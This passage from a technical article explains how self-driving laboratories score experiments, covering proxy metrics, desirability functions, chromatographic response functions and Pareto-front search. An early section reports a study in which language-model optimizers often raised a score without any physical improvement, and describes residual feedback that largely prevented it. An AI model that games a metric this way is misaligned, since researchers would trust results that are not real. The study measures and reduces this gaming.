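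That ranking is right if the aim is green light near 520 nanometres, but if the aim is total brightness, the optimizer has raised the score by changing the colour rather than increasing the brightness. The error can also hide an improvement, because a sample that became twice as bright while its peak moved from 520 to 540 nanometres would lose more than two-thirds of its score. Using peak height instead of area would not help if the software still measured only inside the window.

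The stray light in OPERA's simulated beam-shaping task is a documented case of a related failure.

### The OPERA experiment

In OPERA, the simulated optical experiments described earlier, the score could rise without any physical improvement. Xu and colleagues cut the rate of these false gains from 23.6–39.0% of decisions to 0.9–1.9% by showing the language models separate readings, called residuals, alongside the score.

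A residual measures how far the experiment departs from one specified physical condition, and the software can calculate it from data available during the run. In beam shaping, the residuals measured mismatch with the target pattern and light outside the intended region. The second task was to reconstruct a surface in three dimensions from patterns projected onto it. The score could rise because the reconstruction seemed to cover more of the surface without containing more valid depth measurements, so the residuals measured unusable depths and gaps. In interferometry, which recovers a light wave's phase from interference fringes, the residuals measured how well the fringes fitted the measurement model. False gains were less common in that task because a better fit usually meant a better phase map.

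A decision counted as a false gain if the score rose by more than its test-retest tolerance (the variation expected when repeating the same measurement) but physical performance, judged against the withheld reference, did not improve by more than its own tolerance. A very small real improvement could therefore count as no improvement. The team recalculated the rates with 25 combinations of tolerances, and the gap between the two kinds of feedback remained in all of them.

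The main analysis covered 7,486 valid decisions by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max on 90 problems. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked on a smaller set of problems that the team analysed separately. The percentages refer to all decisions, including any that left the score unchanged or lowered it, so the share of false gains among decisions that raised the score must have been at least as high.

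In one control, the team combined all the residuals into one equally weighted violation score and showed it to the models next to the original score. This control is especially relevant to ordinary optimizers, which often receive a single number. The combined score cut false gains from 39.5% to 11.6% of decisions. They fell to 2.3% when the models saw the residuals separately and could tell which condition had failed.

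The team later tested protocols on three real instruments. They froze the protocols first and sent no residuals back to the models, so these tests don't show how often false gains occur in a live campaign.

The team also compared their system with constrained Bayesian optimization on experimental budget and final performance, but didn't compare false gains. The language models used 2.6% less of the full budget under unfamiliar conditions and had no advantage under familiar ones. A fixed rule that chose operations from the same residuals, without a language model, came within about 1% of their overall budget. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the residuals, which people had to design from their knowledge of the instruments.

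### Finding the mechanism in the data

The best run may simply have been lucky, so it is worth repeating before looking for a more complicated explanation. Reizman and colleagues' first campaign ran one recipe five times and got yields of 72.2, 78.7, 80.7, 91.3 and 92.8%. The 92.8% run, which is run 79 in the table above, had a turnover number of 83.9, but the average for the recipe was 75.2.

If the gain survives repetition, the campaign's records can help to identify its source.

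| Possible mechanism | What to check | Telling sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking denominator | Numerator and denominator separately | The score rises while the numerator falls |
| Stopping early | Conversion and yield against reaction time | The best scores cluster at the shortest times, with much material unreacted |
| Moving signal | The score recalculated from raw data with a wider window | The gain shrinks or disappears |
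| Missing cost | Other recorded quantities against the score | Impurity, defects or material use rise with the score |

From run 79 to run 10, for example, yield and catalyst loading both fell by a little over half, while turnover number rose by 1%. By this score alone, run 10 is slightly better, but its recipe made less than half as much product.

A setting at the edge of its allowed range is a weaker clue. In two of Baumgartner and colleagues' simulated reactions, the best recipe used the lowest catalyst loading allowed, so a wider range might have led the search to use even less. But the yield was still 90.4%, so the recipe was fine. Three of the four optima in Reizman and colleagues' real campaigns were at the highest temperature allowed, which may only mean that those reactions worked better when hot.

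These checks depend on what the laboratory saved. It can't widen a spectral window if the software discarded the rest of the spectrum, or plot a drawback that nobody measured. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends optimizing a proxy and then testing the property that matters in use, and cites researchers who optimized an electrolyte and then tested it in cells. That test is more informative if it includes a few samples with middling scores. If the top-scoring sample performs no better than they do, the score has stopped tracking the property, even if the cause is still unknown.

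## Combining several measurements into one score

When a score omits a quantity that matters, the obvious remedy is to add it. A chemist who wants high yield and low catalyst use then has to decide how much extra catalyst one more percentage point of yield is worth. A composite score combines several figures of merit into a single number, so the optimizer applies that decision every time it chooses an experiment.

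### Weighted sums

The simplest composite score multiplies each figure of merit by a weight and adds up the results. For the three invented green emitters, one such score is

score = area − k × FWHM,

where k is the amount of area the designer would give up to make the peak one nanometre narrower. If k is below 48, recipe B wins because it has the largest area. Between 48 and about 1,600, C wins, and above that A wins because it has the narrowest peak. The score ignores colour, so it doesn't count against C that its peak is 13 nanometres away from the other two.

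If k were set to 1, linewidth would have practically no effect on the score, because the areas are in the tens of thousands and the widths in the tens. The effect of k also depends on the units. Near 520 nanometres, a width of 20 nanometres is about 0.09 electronvolts, so entering widths in electronvolts without changing k would make linewidth count about 220 times less.

Designers can convert each measurement to a common scale, such as 0 to 1, before adding them. But a weighted sum still allows compensation, where a high score on one term offsets a failure on another. Suppose brightness, linewidth and colour count equally. A sample that is far too dim to use but has a perfect linewidth and colour scores 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.67. It ranks above a usable sample that scores 0.6 on all three.

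Adding measurements together lets a good result on one property make up for a poor result on another, which is fine when the properties can be exchanged. If every term is an amount of money, such as the value of the product and the price of the catalyst, a plain sum is the right score. A sum is harder to defend for a display material, because extra brightness does not make a yellow emitter green. A weighted sum can also miss some of the best trade-offs, no matter which weights the designer chooses.

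### Scales that move during the campaign

A common way to put measurements on a 0-to-1 scale is to use the lowest and highest values seen so far:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

This avoids choosing limits in advance, but each new extreme value changes the scores of earlier samples. Suppose the score is the average of scaled area and scaled narrowness, and a fourth sample is almost blank, with an area of 500 and an FWHM of 30 nanometres.

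| Recipe | Score from three samples | Score after the fourth sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.865 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.828 | 0.856 |

A now ranks above C, although neither sample has changed. The blank, a failed experiment, widened the observed range of areas from 6,920 to 25,580, so each unit of area now counts for about a quarter as much. The range of widths stayed the same, so the effective weight of area has fallen relative to width.

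If the software recalculates every old score when the scale changes, the surrogate has to fit a different function from the one it fitted in the previous round, and a plot of the best score so far can fall for no physical reason. If it applies the new scale only to new results, the data set mixes scores from different scales. *BoTier* (Haddadnia, Grashoff and Strieth-Kalthoff, 2025) points out a related problem in Chimera, a widely used scoring method for objectives ranked by priority. Chimera shifts its terms by the highest values observed, so the score of one experiment depends on all the others.

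The remedy is to fix the limits before the campaign, using knowledge of the material and the instrument. By contrast, stretching or shifting the finished score is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the samples.

### Chromatographic response functions

Analytical chemists faced these problems decades ago, when they began to automate chromatography. A chromatograph sends a mixture through a column, and the components come out at different times, appearing as a series of peaks in the detector signal. Chemists want a short run with every peak separate from its neighbours, but a faster run tends to crowd the peaks together. Resolution measures the distance between two neighbouring peaks relative to their widths. For symmetrical peaks, a resolution of 1.5 usually means the signal returns to the baseline between them.

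A chromatographic response function combines such quantities into one number. J. C. Berridge published a well-known one in 1982 for optimization without an operator. In the form that Rakić, Jančić Stojanović and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Seven Chromatographic Response Functions on Simulated and Experimentally Obtained Chromatograms*, used for their calculations, it is

score = ΣRᵢ + L^w₁ − w₂ |T_A − T_L| − w₃ |T₁ − T₀|.

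Rᵢ is the resolution of the i-th pair of neighbouring peaks, and L is the number of peaks. T_L is the time of the last peak, and T_A is the longest acceptable time. T₁ is the time of the first peak, and T₀ is the earliest time the chemist wants it to appear. w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights.

The weight w₁ can change what the score measures. Cela, Barroso and Perez-Bustamante (1989), in *Objective Functions in Experimental and Simulated Chromatographic Optimization*, describe a version that counts any resolution above 2 as 2. Ten well-separated peaks then add 18 points for resolution and, with w₁ set to 2 as Berridge recommended, another 100 for their number. Cela and colleagues conclude that for mixtures of medium complexity the score simply counts peaks. In their simulations, setting w₁ to 2 also produced a rougher response surface than setting it to 0, which makes a search more likely to stop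 at a local optimum.

Some other functions add up the logarithm of the ratio of each peak pair's resolution to the desired resolution. With a desired resolution of 1.5 and a weight of 3, a pair with a resolution of 0.5 lowers the score by 3.3 points. If the two peaks merge completely and the software counts them as one, the sum no longer includes that penalty, so losing a peak can appear to improve the separation, as Cela and colleagues note. Later versions added a penalty for missing peaks, but someone had to choose its size by trial and error.

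Rakić and colleagues compared seven response functions on six simulated chromatograms with five peaks each. The table gives their results for Berridge's function, with all three weights equal to 1. The last column applies the cap of 2 to the same data.

| Chromatogram | Lowest resolution | Run time (min) | Berridge's score | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 11.0 | 31.18 | 10.26 |
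| 2 | 2.94 | 7.9 | 22.27 | 10.30 |
| 3 | 5.06 | 13.8 | 27.95 | 8.90 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 10.0 | 29.29 | 9.85 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 19.70 | 7.04 |
| 6 | 1.68 | 7.9 | 7.79 | 7.78 |

Without the cap, chromatograms 1 and 4 score highest even though both have overlapping peaks, because the wide gaps between their other peaks, with resolutions above 9, outweigh the overlaps. Chromatogram 6 scores lowest, although it separates every peak in under eight minutes.

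With the cap, chromatogram 2 narrowly ranks first, but 4 still scores higher than 3 and 6. Chromatogram 6 loses 4.3 points on the two time terms, partly because its last peak came 2.1 minutes before the ten-minute limit. The formula uses the absolute difference from the limit, so it penalizes a run for finishing early just as it would for finishing late by the same amount.

The seven functions produced five different rankings. Only two matched the order the team wanted, which was chromatograms 2 and 6 tied for first, followed by 3, 1, 5 and 4. Both score each pair of peaks by the valley between them, and a fully separated pair contributes 1, so one wide gap can't make up for an overlap elsewhere. One of the two was the team's own function, so its success is not surprising. The other gave little weight to time. It scored chromatograms 2 and 3 at 8.05 and 8.03, although 3 took almost six minutes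 longer.

The team also ran a mixture of five drugs under varied conditions and scored the 18 real chromatograms. The functions mostly ranked the same chromatograms best and worst but ordered the rest very differently. An optimizer fits its surrogate to all the results, so misleading scores for the middling ones can lead it toward the wrong optimum.

Niezen and Desmet (2024), in *A new chromatographic response function with automatically adapting weight factor*, tested how often such scores lead to the right settings. On 100 simulated samples, the most common functions missed the best settings about 50 to 60% of the time. Their own function, in which the weight on time changes with the quality of the separation, found them for every sample. They defined the best settings as those that gave the highest resolution in the shortest possible time, and designed their function to find exactly those,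 so a chemist with different priorities might see a smaller advantage.

The choice of response function also affects how quickly a search succeeds. *Comparison of optimization algorithms for automated method development of gradient profiles* (2025) tested six optimizers and found that their efficiency depended strongly on both the response function and the sample. Polymers are harder to score because they often emerge as broad distributions instead of separate peaks. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Polymer Characterization* describes the response function as the apparent "prime bottleneck" in closed-loop chromatography.

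### Desirability functions

Desirability functions put each measurement on a fixed scale from 0, which is unacceptable, to 1, which is fully satisfactory. E. C. Harrington introduced them in 1965 with smooth curves. When larger values are better, his function is

d = exp(−exp(−(b₀ + b₁y))),

where the designer sets b₀ and b₁ by choosing the desirability of two values of the measurement y. For a target halfway between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, it is

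d = exp(−|y′|ⁿ), with y′ = (2y − U − L) / (U − L).

This equals 1 at the target and 0.37 at either limit, and it approaches zero beyond them without reaching it.

In 1980, George Derringer and Ronald Suich replaced these curves with simpler ones that do reach 0 and 1. *Multiple responses*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives three forms of the simpler curves, where T is the target or a value that is good enough.

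| Goal | d = 0 | In between | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger is better | y below L | ((y − L) / (T − L))^s | y above T |
| Smaller is better | y above U | ((U − y) / (U − T))^s | y below T |
| On target | y below L or above U | ((y − L) / (T − L))^s below T; ((U − y) / (U − T))^t above T | y equal to T |

The exponents s and t set how quickly desirability rises between the limit and the target. Halfway between the two, an exponent of 1 gives a desirability of 0.5. An exponent of 2 gives 0.25, which keeps desirability low until the measurement is close to the target, while an exponent of 0.5 gives 0.71 and rewards early progress.

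The overall desirability D is the geometric mean of the individual values. With weights w₁ to w_k, it is

D = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × … × d_k^w_k)^(1 / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)).

With equal weights, the combined score D is the k-th root of the product of the k individual scores d. If any d is zero, D is zero, however good the other measurements are.

### Scoring the three recipes

Suppose the designer of the green emitter sets these limits, with all exponents and weights equal to 1:

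- Area: desirability rises from 0 at 10,000 to 1 at 30,000.
- FWHM: desirability falls from 1 at 18 nanometres to 0 at 40.
- Wavelength: desirability is 1 at 520 nanometres and falls to 0 at 505 and 535.

| Recipe | Area | FWHM | Wavelength | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

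A scores highest on both averages. C scores well on area and width, but its colour is close to the limit, which lowers its geometric mean.

Now suppose the designer decides that an area below 18,000 is unacceptable and raises the floor from 10,000.

| Recipe | Area, new floor | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

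B now has the highest geometric mean, but A still has the highest arithmetic mean. A's area of 19,160 is only just above the new floor, so its desirability for area falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. The product inside A's geometric mean falls by the same factor, while its arithmetic mean falls by only 0.12. B overtakes A on the geometric mean when the floor rises above about 16,850.

Raising the floor also changed the slope above it, and so the value of each extra unit of area. The designer may have thought of the floor only as a minimum requirement, which all three recipes still meet. Weights have a similarly large effect. With the higher floor and double weight on linewidth, A leads again with 0.53, followed by C with 0.46 and B with 0.43. Scoring a few familiar samples with several plausible floors and weights before a campaign is a useful way to see whether the winner changes.

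### Zeros, ceilings and flat regions

If any measurement scores zero, the geometric mean is zero, so high scores on the other measurements cannot compensate. With the higher floor, a sample with an area of 17,000 and a perfect width and colour would have an arithmetic mean of 0.67, ahead of B's 0.63, but a geometric mean of zero.

Vetoes can also hide nearly all the information gathered in a campaign. Derringer and Suich's example was a tyre-tread rubber with varying amounts of silica, a coupling agent and sulphur. They wanted an abrasion index above 120, a modulus (a measure of stiffness) above 1,000, an elongation at break between 400 and 600, and a hardness between 60 and 75. NIST reproduces the measurements from all 20 runs. Only two met all four requirements, so the other 18 would have an overall desirability of zero.

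Those two runs used the same recipe, which was run six times in the experiment and gave elongations of 380, 380, 430, 430, 390 and 390. The same recipe could therefore count as acceptable or worthless because of ordinary variation around the limit of 400.

Zero scores also don't show the optimizer which direction to search. Elongations of 390 and 240 both score zero, although 390 is almost good enough. If every sample in the opening batch scores zero, a surrogate fitted to the finished score can learn only where the failures were. It can help to start with wider limits, or to replace zero with a small value such as 0.01 so that the other measurements still affect the score. Harrington's curves never reach zero, but they become almost flat far from the target.

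The ceiling at 1 limits the damage from a bad reading. Suppose a detector fault gives recipe A an area of 300,000. With the original limits, its desirability for area is 1 and its geometric mean rises from 0.75 to 0.97. If the straight line continued above 1, the area term would be 14.5 and the mean 2.36, far higher than any real sample could reach. Even with the ceiling, a score of 0.97 could send the search to the wrong place.

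The ceiling also removes any reward for real improvement beyond the target. Samples with areas of 30,000 and 60,000 get the same area score, even though the second is brighter. That is right if 30,000 is enough for the application. But if the designer chose 30,000 because no earlier sample had done better, the ceiling could hide the campaign's best discovery.

### Combining before or after modelling

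The dye and perovskite quantum-dot campaigns described earlier predicted each measurement separately and then combined the predictions into a score, instead of fitting one surrogate to the finished score. Haddadnia and colleagues call the first approach "predict then score" and the second "score then predict".

The tyre-tread study shows how much it can matter whether the individual properties or the combined score is modelled. Derringer and Suich's method fits a model to each of the four properties, so all 20 runs contribute information, including the 18 that would score zero. In NIST's version of the analysis, the best predicted recipe has an overall desirability of 0.596. The closest recipe tested scores zero, because its abrasion index was 116 and the minimum was 120. A model fitted to the combined scores would have included only that zero, not how close the recipe came to passing. NIST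 recommends confirming the predicted recipe with new runs, particularly since the model for modulus fits poorly.

The classical method puts the predicted means into the desirability functions and ignores their uncertainty. Bayesian optimization can include the uncertainty by drawing many possible outcomes from the surrogates, scoring each one and averaging the scores. Suppose the surrogate predicts a FWHM of 42 nanometres with a standard deviation of 4, and desirability reaches zero at 40. The predicted mean scores zero, but there is a 31% chance that the true width is below 40, so the average desirability is 0.036. A candidate with a predicted width of 60 and the same uncertainty would average practically zero, so the averages show which candidate is closer to being acceptable.

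Haddadnia and colleagues tested the two approaches on four mathematical test problems, with 50 simulated campaigns for each. They added an objective that depended only on the settings, as reagent cost does. Modelling the measurements separately was faster in every case. They first attributed this to the added objective, because a surrogate fitted to the finished score has to relearn a quantity that the software could calculate exactly, but the advantage remained without it. They suggest that two separate quantities may be easier to learn than one complicated combination.

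They found the same pattern in four simulated chemical processes, including a Suzuki coupling and a silver nanoparticle synthesis, and fitting the finished score never gave better results. The team used its own composite score, which has thresholds and flat regions, so the advantage may be smaller for a smooth weighted sum.

Separate models also don't account for errors that measurements share. Area and FWHM, for example, come from the same peak, so separate models may allow combinations of the two that the material can't produce. In most of Haddadnia and colleagues' tests, however, models that learned correlations between the objectives did no better than separate ones.

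In *Machine learning-guided realization of full-color high-quantum-yield carbon quantum dots*, Guo, Lu and colleagues combined predictions of wavelength and quantum yield into one score during a live campaign to make bright dots in seven colours, from purple to red. The score added up the best quantum yield in each colour, as a fraction between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 10 for every colour whose best yield reached 50%. One model predicted wavelength and another predicted yield for about 20 million possible recipes, and the software ranked the recipes by score.

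The bonus kept a high yield in one colour from making up for a low yield in another, because an increase in yield alone could add no more than 1 point. Raising the best cyan yield from 59% to 94% added only 0.35 points, while bringing one more colour up to 50% added over 10. The campaign started with 23 random recipes and added 40 chosen by the models. The score rose from about 54 to 75.44, and every colour ended with a best yield above 60%.

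That score depends on where the boundaries between colours are set. The team counted 489 nanometres as cyan and 490 as green, so two almost identical dots could earn two bonuses. A designer who needs clearly different colours could give each colour a target wavelength and reduce desirability as a dot's wavelength moves from the target towards a boundary.

Combining measurements afterwards requires the same set from every experiment, which chromatography may not provide because peaks merge, split and change places. *Chemometric Strategies for Fully Automated Interpretive Method Development in Liquid Chromatography* (Bos, Boelrijk and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoLC, a system that offers two strategies. One identifies each compound across several runs, models how long it stays in the column, simulates 2,000 candidate methods per round and scores the simulated chromatograms. The other uses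 Bayesian optimization and does not need to track individual compounds.

The modelling strategy and Bayesian optimization both reached an optimum within four to ten rounds. Bos and colleagues found the modelling strategy more efficient but dependent on correct peak tracking, and Bayesian optimization more flexible. This comparison is only rough because they tried the strategies on different samples and instruments. Their score for simulated separations still capped each resolution at 2, like the 1980s version of Berridge's function.

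### Criticism and current software

Desirability functions have sharp corners at their limits and targets. Optimizers that follow slopes can have trouble at these corners, and they get no direction from the flat parts. Haddadnia and colleagues replaced similar corners and steps in their score with smooth approximations so that the software could calculate a slope everywhere.

They also object that a score combined before modelling may have no physical meaning, which makes it hard to build prior knowledge into the surrogate. A chemist may know roughly how temperature affects yield, but is unlikely to know how it affects the cube root of the product of three desirabilities. Combining after modelling avoids this problem, but the choice of limits and weights remains subjective. Cela and colleagues had already raised this concern about chromatographic scores, where different choices can give very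 different results for the same separation.

Despite these objections, the method remains popular. NIST describes it as one of the most widely used in industry for processes with several responses. Marinković (2021) makes a similar claim in *Some Applications of a Novel Desirability Function in Simultaneous Optimization*, which proposes a new function. The statistics program JMP includes the tyre-tread data as a worked example. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, provides Derringer and Suich's functions for the R programming language.

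Some software for closed-loop experiments now uses desirability too. BayBE, the default optimizer in Möller and colleagues' agent system, can combine several targets with a weighted geometric or arithmetic mean. The user still has to choose which mean to use, and in the emitter example with the higher floor, that choice alone determines whether A or B scores higher.

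## Searching for the best trade-offs instead of one score

With a composite score, designers must decide how much of one measurement to trade for another before they have seen which combinations are possible. They can instead keep the measurements separate, let the optimizer search for the best available trade-offs, and choose among them at the end.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. Moving from one point on the front to another improves one objective and worsens another.

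For the three invented green emitters, with a target of 520 nanometres, the objectives are:

| Recipe | Area (higher is better) | FWHM in nm (lower is better) | Wavelength error in nm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,160 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 26,080 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 25,550 | 24 | 13 |

All three are on the front. A has the narrowest peak and B has the largest area. C is best on neither measure, but neither A nor B dominates it, because A has a smaller area than C and B has a wider peak.

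A fourth recipe with an area of 18,000, a FWHM of 22 nanometres and no wavelength error would drop out, because A beats it on two measurements and ties on the third. Dominance removes such recipes without any weights, but it doesn't rank the ones that remain, so somebody still has to choose among them.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Repeating a weighted-sum search with many different weights can miss parts of the front, because some good compromises never score highest under any weights. Suppose two objectives run from 0 to 1 and a campaign has produced the results (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None dominates another. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their scores are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the extremes always beats the middle result.

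The middle result is not selected because it lies below the straight line between the other two, where the front curves inward. If it were at (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

Scoring each result by its worst shortfall from the ideal point (1, 1) gives a different answer:

worst shortfall = max(1 − f₁, 1 − f₂).

The shortfalls are 1, 0.6 and 1, so this method, called Chebyshev scalarization, picks the middle result. Changing the weights on the two shortfalls selects different points, including those in dents in the front. Some search methods draw new random weights for every batch to cover the whole front. The geometric mean used in desirability functions would also pick the middle result, since both extremes score zero.

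### Hypervolume and its expected improvement

Another way to search for a whole front is to maximize its hypervolume. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area that the results dominate, bounded by a reference point set at the worst values of interest.

Take only area and linewidth for the three emitters, and put the reference point at an area of 10,000 and a FWHM of 40 nanometres, where the original desirability functions reached zero. Counting area in thousands, A beats the reference by 9.16 in area and 20 in linewidth, C by 15.55 and 16, and B by 16.08 and 5. Each recipe dominates a rectangle with those sides. The rectangles overlap, so we add up the tallest one in each strip:

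1. From 0 to 9.16, A's rectangle is tallest: 9.16 × 20 = 183.2.
2. From 9.16 to 15.55, C's is tallest: 6.39 × 16 = 102.2.
3. From 15.55 to 16.08, only B's remains: 0.53 × 5 = 2.7.

The hypervolume is 288.1.

*Accelerated Multi-Objective Alloy Discovery through Efficient Bayesian Methods* (2024) lists four things that can happen when a new result arrives. An existing point may dominate it, or it may extend the front, replace one point, or replace several. Hypervolume stays the same in the first case and grows in the other three. Expected hypervolume improvement is the average growth over everything the surrogates still allow:

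EHVI(x) = E[HV(front with the new result f(x)) − HV(current front)].

Suppose the surrogates predict that a candidate's area will be either 20,000 or 28,000 and its FWHM either 19 or 29 nanometres, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Area | FWHM (nm) | Effect on the front | Growth in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 19 | Replaces A, B and C | 89.9 |
| 28,000 | 29 | Replaces B | 24.3 |
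| 20,000 | 19 | Replaces A | 13.4 |
| 20,000 | 29 | None, because C dominates it | 0 |

The average is 31.9. A candidate certain to have an area of 22,000 and a FWHM of 21 nanometres would extend the front between A and C but add only 8.5, so the loop runs the uncertain candidate. The uncertain candidate's average prediction, an area of 24,000 and a FWHM of 24 nanometres, would add nothing because C dominates it. As with ordinary expected improvement, the uncertainty makes the candidate worth trying. Real software does the same calculation with continuous distributions.

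### How preferences come back in

A hypervolume search needs no weights, but the choice of reference point also affects how much each trade-off counts. The table shows how much hypervolume the front would lose without each recipe, for two reference points.

| Recipe | Reference at 10,000 and 40 nm | Reference at 0 and 100 nm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36.6 | 76.6 |
| B | 2.7 | 34.5 |
| C | 70.3 | 70.3 |

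Moving the reference point farther away increases the contributions of A and B, the recipes at the ends, and A's contribution becomes larger than C's. C's contribution stays the same because C lies between A and B. If the reference FWHM were 34 nanometres, B would contribute nothing.

In *Mapping pareto fronts for efficient multi-objective materials discovery* (2023), a Bayesian method based on hypervolume reached the front on simulated problems within 20 rounds of eight experiments. On two of the problems, a large share of its experiments then clustered along one edge, where the first objective was at its best possible value. The paper attributes this to the reference point, which was set at 11 on both axes although the fronts lay between 0 and 1.

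It's easy to move the reference point the wrong way. To favour an objective, the designer has to raise its reference value. When Liu and Kalinin (2025), in *The Power of the Pareto Front*, lowered it for one of two rewards in a toy problem, the recommended settings moved away from that reward's maximum. The same would happen in the emitter example, because lowering the reference area increases the contribution of A, the recipe with the smallest area.

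Changing the units of an axis makes no difference if the reference point changes with it, because every area is multiplied by the same factor. This is an advantage over a weighted sum. But an objective still has less influence if its range is small compared with its distance from the reference point. Liu and Kalinin tuned a microscope that taps a fine tip along a surface. They placed the reference point a fixed distance below the maximum of each reward, so a reward that varied little could add little hypervolume. One reward was meant to stop the tip from pressing too hard, which can damage the tip and the sample. On a silicon test grating, only about 3% of the pixels affected this reward, and it had little influence on the search.

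### Film conductivity against temperature

MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, used a laboratory called Ada to make palladium films by heating a dissolved palladium salt so that it reacted with a fuel. Hotter processing usually gives a more conductive film but rules out many plastics as a base. Because the temperature limit depends on the plastic, the team considered the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between conductivity and temperature, more useful than the best film at one fixed temperature.

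Ada varied the mix of two fuels, the fuel-to-oxidizer ratio, the solution concentration and the processing temperature (180 to 280 °C). The team ran the campaign four times, each time starting with eight recipes they chose by hand and continuing with more than 50 that the software chose by expected hypervolume improvement. In total, Ada made 253 films.

The reference point was 280 °C and 5% of the highest conductivity so far. Because the conductivity reference moved with the maximum, the team didn't need to know in advance how conductive the films would be. But a film just above the 5% floor could fall below it once a more conductive film raised the maximum.

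All four fronts showed a clear trade-off, with no single best recipe. Below 200 °C, conductive films needed mostly acetylacetone as fuel, but at higher temperatures glycine-rich mixtures also reached the front. A search with one temperature limit could easily have missed this difference.

A front collects the highest readings at each temperature, so lucky measurements are more likely to end up on it. MacLeod and colleagues also put the uncertainty of each conductivity at 20%, so they had good reason to retest the recipes. They used three of the recipes to spray-coat glass slides, covering a larger area than before, and made three samples of each. The recipe at 191 °C gave 1.1 × 10⁵ siemens per metre, about 1% of the conductivity of solid palladium. The one at 226 °C gave 2.0 × 10⁶, which is 18 times higher and at the lower end of the range for films made by sputtering in a vacuum. Earlier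 work with this type of synthesis had needed 250 °C. The recipes worked with a different coating method, which is stronger evidence for them than the fronts are.

The team also simulated the search on a model fitted to their data. Without noise, fewer than 100 guided samples did better than 10,000 random ones. Noise reduced the advantage but did not remove it. Random search is easy to beat, though, and we can't tell from this result how many more experiments it takes to find a front than to find one good film.

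### Productivity against waste and impurity

In *Machine learning meets continuous flow chemistry*, Schweidtmann, Clayton and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to two reactions in a heated tube. For the first, in which morpholine replaces a fluorine atom on another molecule, they maximized space-time yield and minimized the E-factor, the mass of waste per mass of product. For the second, a benzylation, they minimized an impurity instead of the E-factor. Both campaigns varied four settings and ran overnight.

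The TS-EMO algorithm draws a random function from each surrogate, treats these functions as the true objectives, and finds their Pareto front. From that front, it picks and runs the experiments that would add the most hypervolume to the front measured so far. The random draws make the search explore.

| Reaction | Starting runs + guided runs | Points on the front | Most productive end | Cleanest end |
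|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpholine | 20 + 48 | 26 | 13,120 kg/m³/h, E-factor 1.6 | 3,650 kg/m³/h, E-factor 0.2 |
| Benzylation | 20 + 58 | 20 | 331 kg/m³/h, 10.0% impurity | 142 kg/m³/h, 2.2% impurity |

The shape of the morpholine front is useful in itself. At the lowest allowed amount of morpholine, shortening the reaction raised productivity with little extra waste. Once the reaction time reached its lower limit, only adding morpholine could raise productivity further, and waste rose steeply. Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that constrained searches like those of Reizman and Baumgartner return only one recipe and no information about this shape.

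The team took logarithms of both objectives, so equal proportional improvements counted equally in the search. Cutting the E-factor from 1.6 to 0.8 counted as much as cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2, although it saves four times as much waste. The team also left out the work-up, the steps that separate and purify the product, so the recipe that produces the least waste in the reactor may not produce the least overall.

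They stopped each campaign by hand in the morning, once the front had at least 20 points. A front with many points can still differ from the true front, and the team acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding the true one in a finite number of experiments.

### Print quality against print time

*Multi-objective Bayesian optimization* (Myung, Deneault and colleagues, 2025) compared three search methods on a 3D printer that made the US Air Force logo from diluted caulk. The objectives were similarity to the target image and a score for print time, and the software controlled six settings, including print speed and line width. Each method ran five campaigns of 100 experiments.

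A small change in speed changes the print time a lot at low speeds but hardly at all at high speeds. The team therefore transformed print time so that the score responded roughly linearly to the settings. This keeps slow prints from dominating the scale, but also changes how much a saved minute counts toward the score.

In the first campaign of each method, Bayesian optimization reached a hypervolume of 0.602 and simulated annealing, an older search method, reached 0.563. The gap was wider among the samples just behind the front. To compare these, the team removed the front, measured the hypervolume of the next one, and repeated this until no samples remained. Fronts with a hypervolume of at least 0.5 contained more than 40% of the Bayesian samples but only about 20% of the annealing samples. Bayesian optimization also did better on a second shape, but by a smaller margin. On an easy simulated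 problem, it was only slightly better than random search.

### What each extra objective costs

Dominance rules out fewer samples as the number of objectives grows. If 100 samples have random, independent values, on average about 5 are on the front with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. When the objectives conflict, even more samples are on the front. The campaign has to spread its experiments over a larger front, and the person choosing at the end has more samples to compare.

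One option is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and preserves variety along the Pareto front. These algorithms usually need many experiments. *Mapping pareto fronts for efficient multi-objective materials discovery* found that an evolutionary search approached the front slowly but then placed more samples near it than the Bayesian search did. The evolutionary search still had a lower hypervolume, because a few points at the extremes can dominate a large area. *Active Learning Guided Design Space Refinement for Scalable Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also notes that hypervolume doesn't measure how many of the truly optimal solutions a search has found.

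Low, Mekki-Berrada and colleagues (2024) combined an evolutionary algorithm with Bayesian optimization in *Evolution-guided Bayesian optimization for constrained multi-objective optimization in self-driving labs*. The evolutionary algorithm and an ordinary acquisition function both propose candidates, and the software ranks all the candidates together by expected hypervolume improvement.

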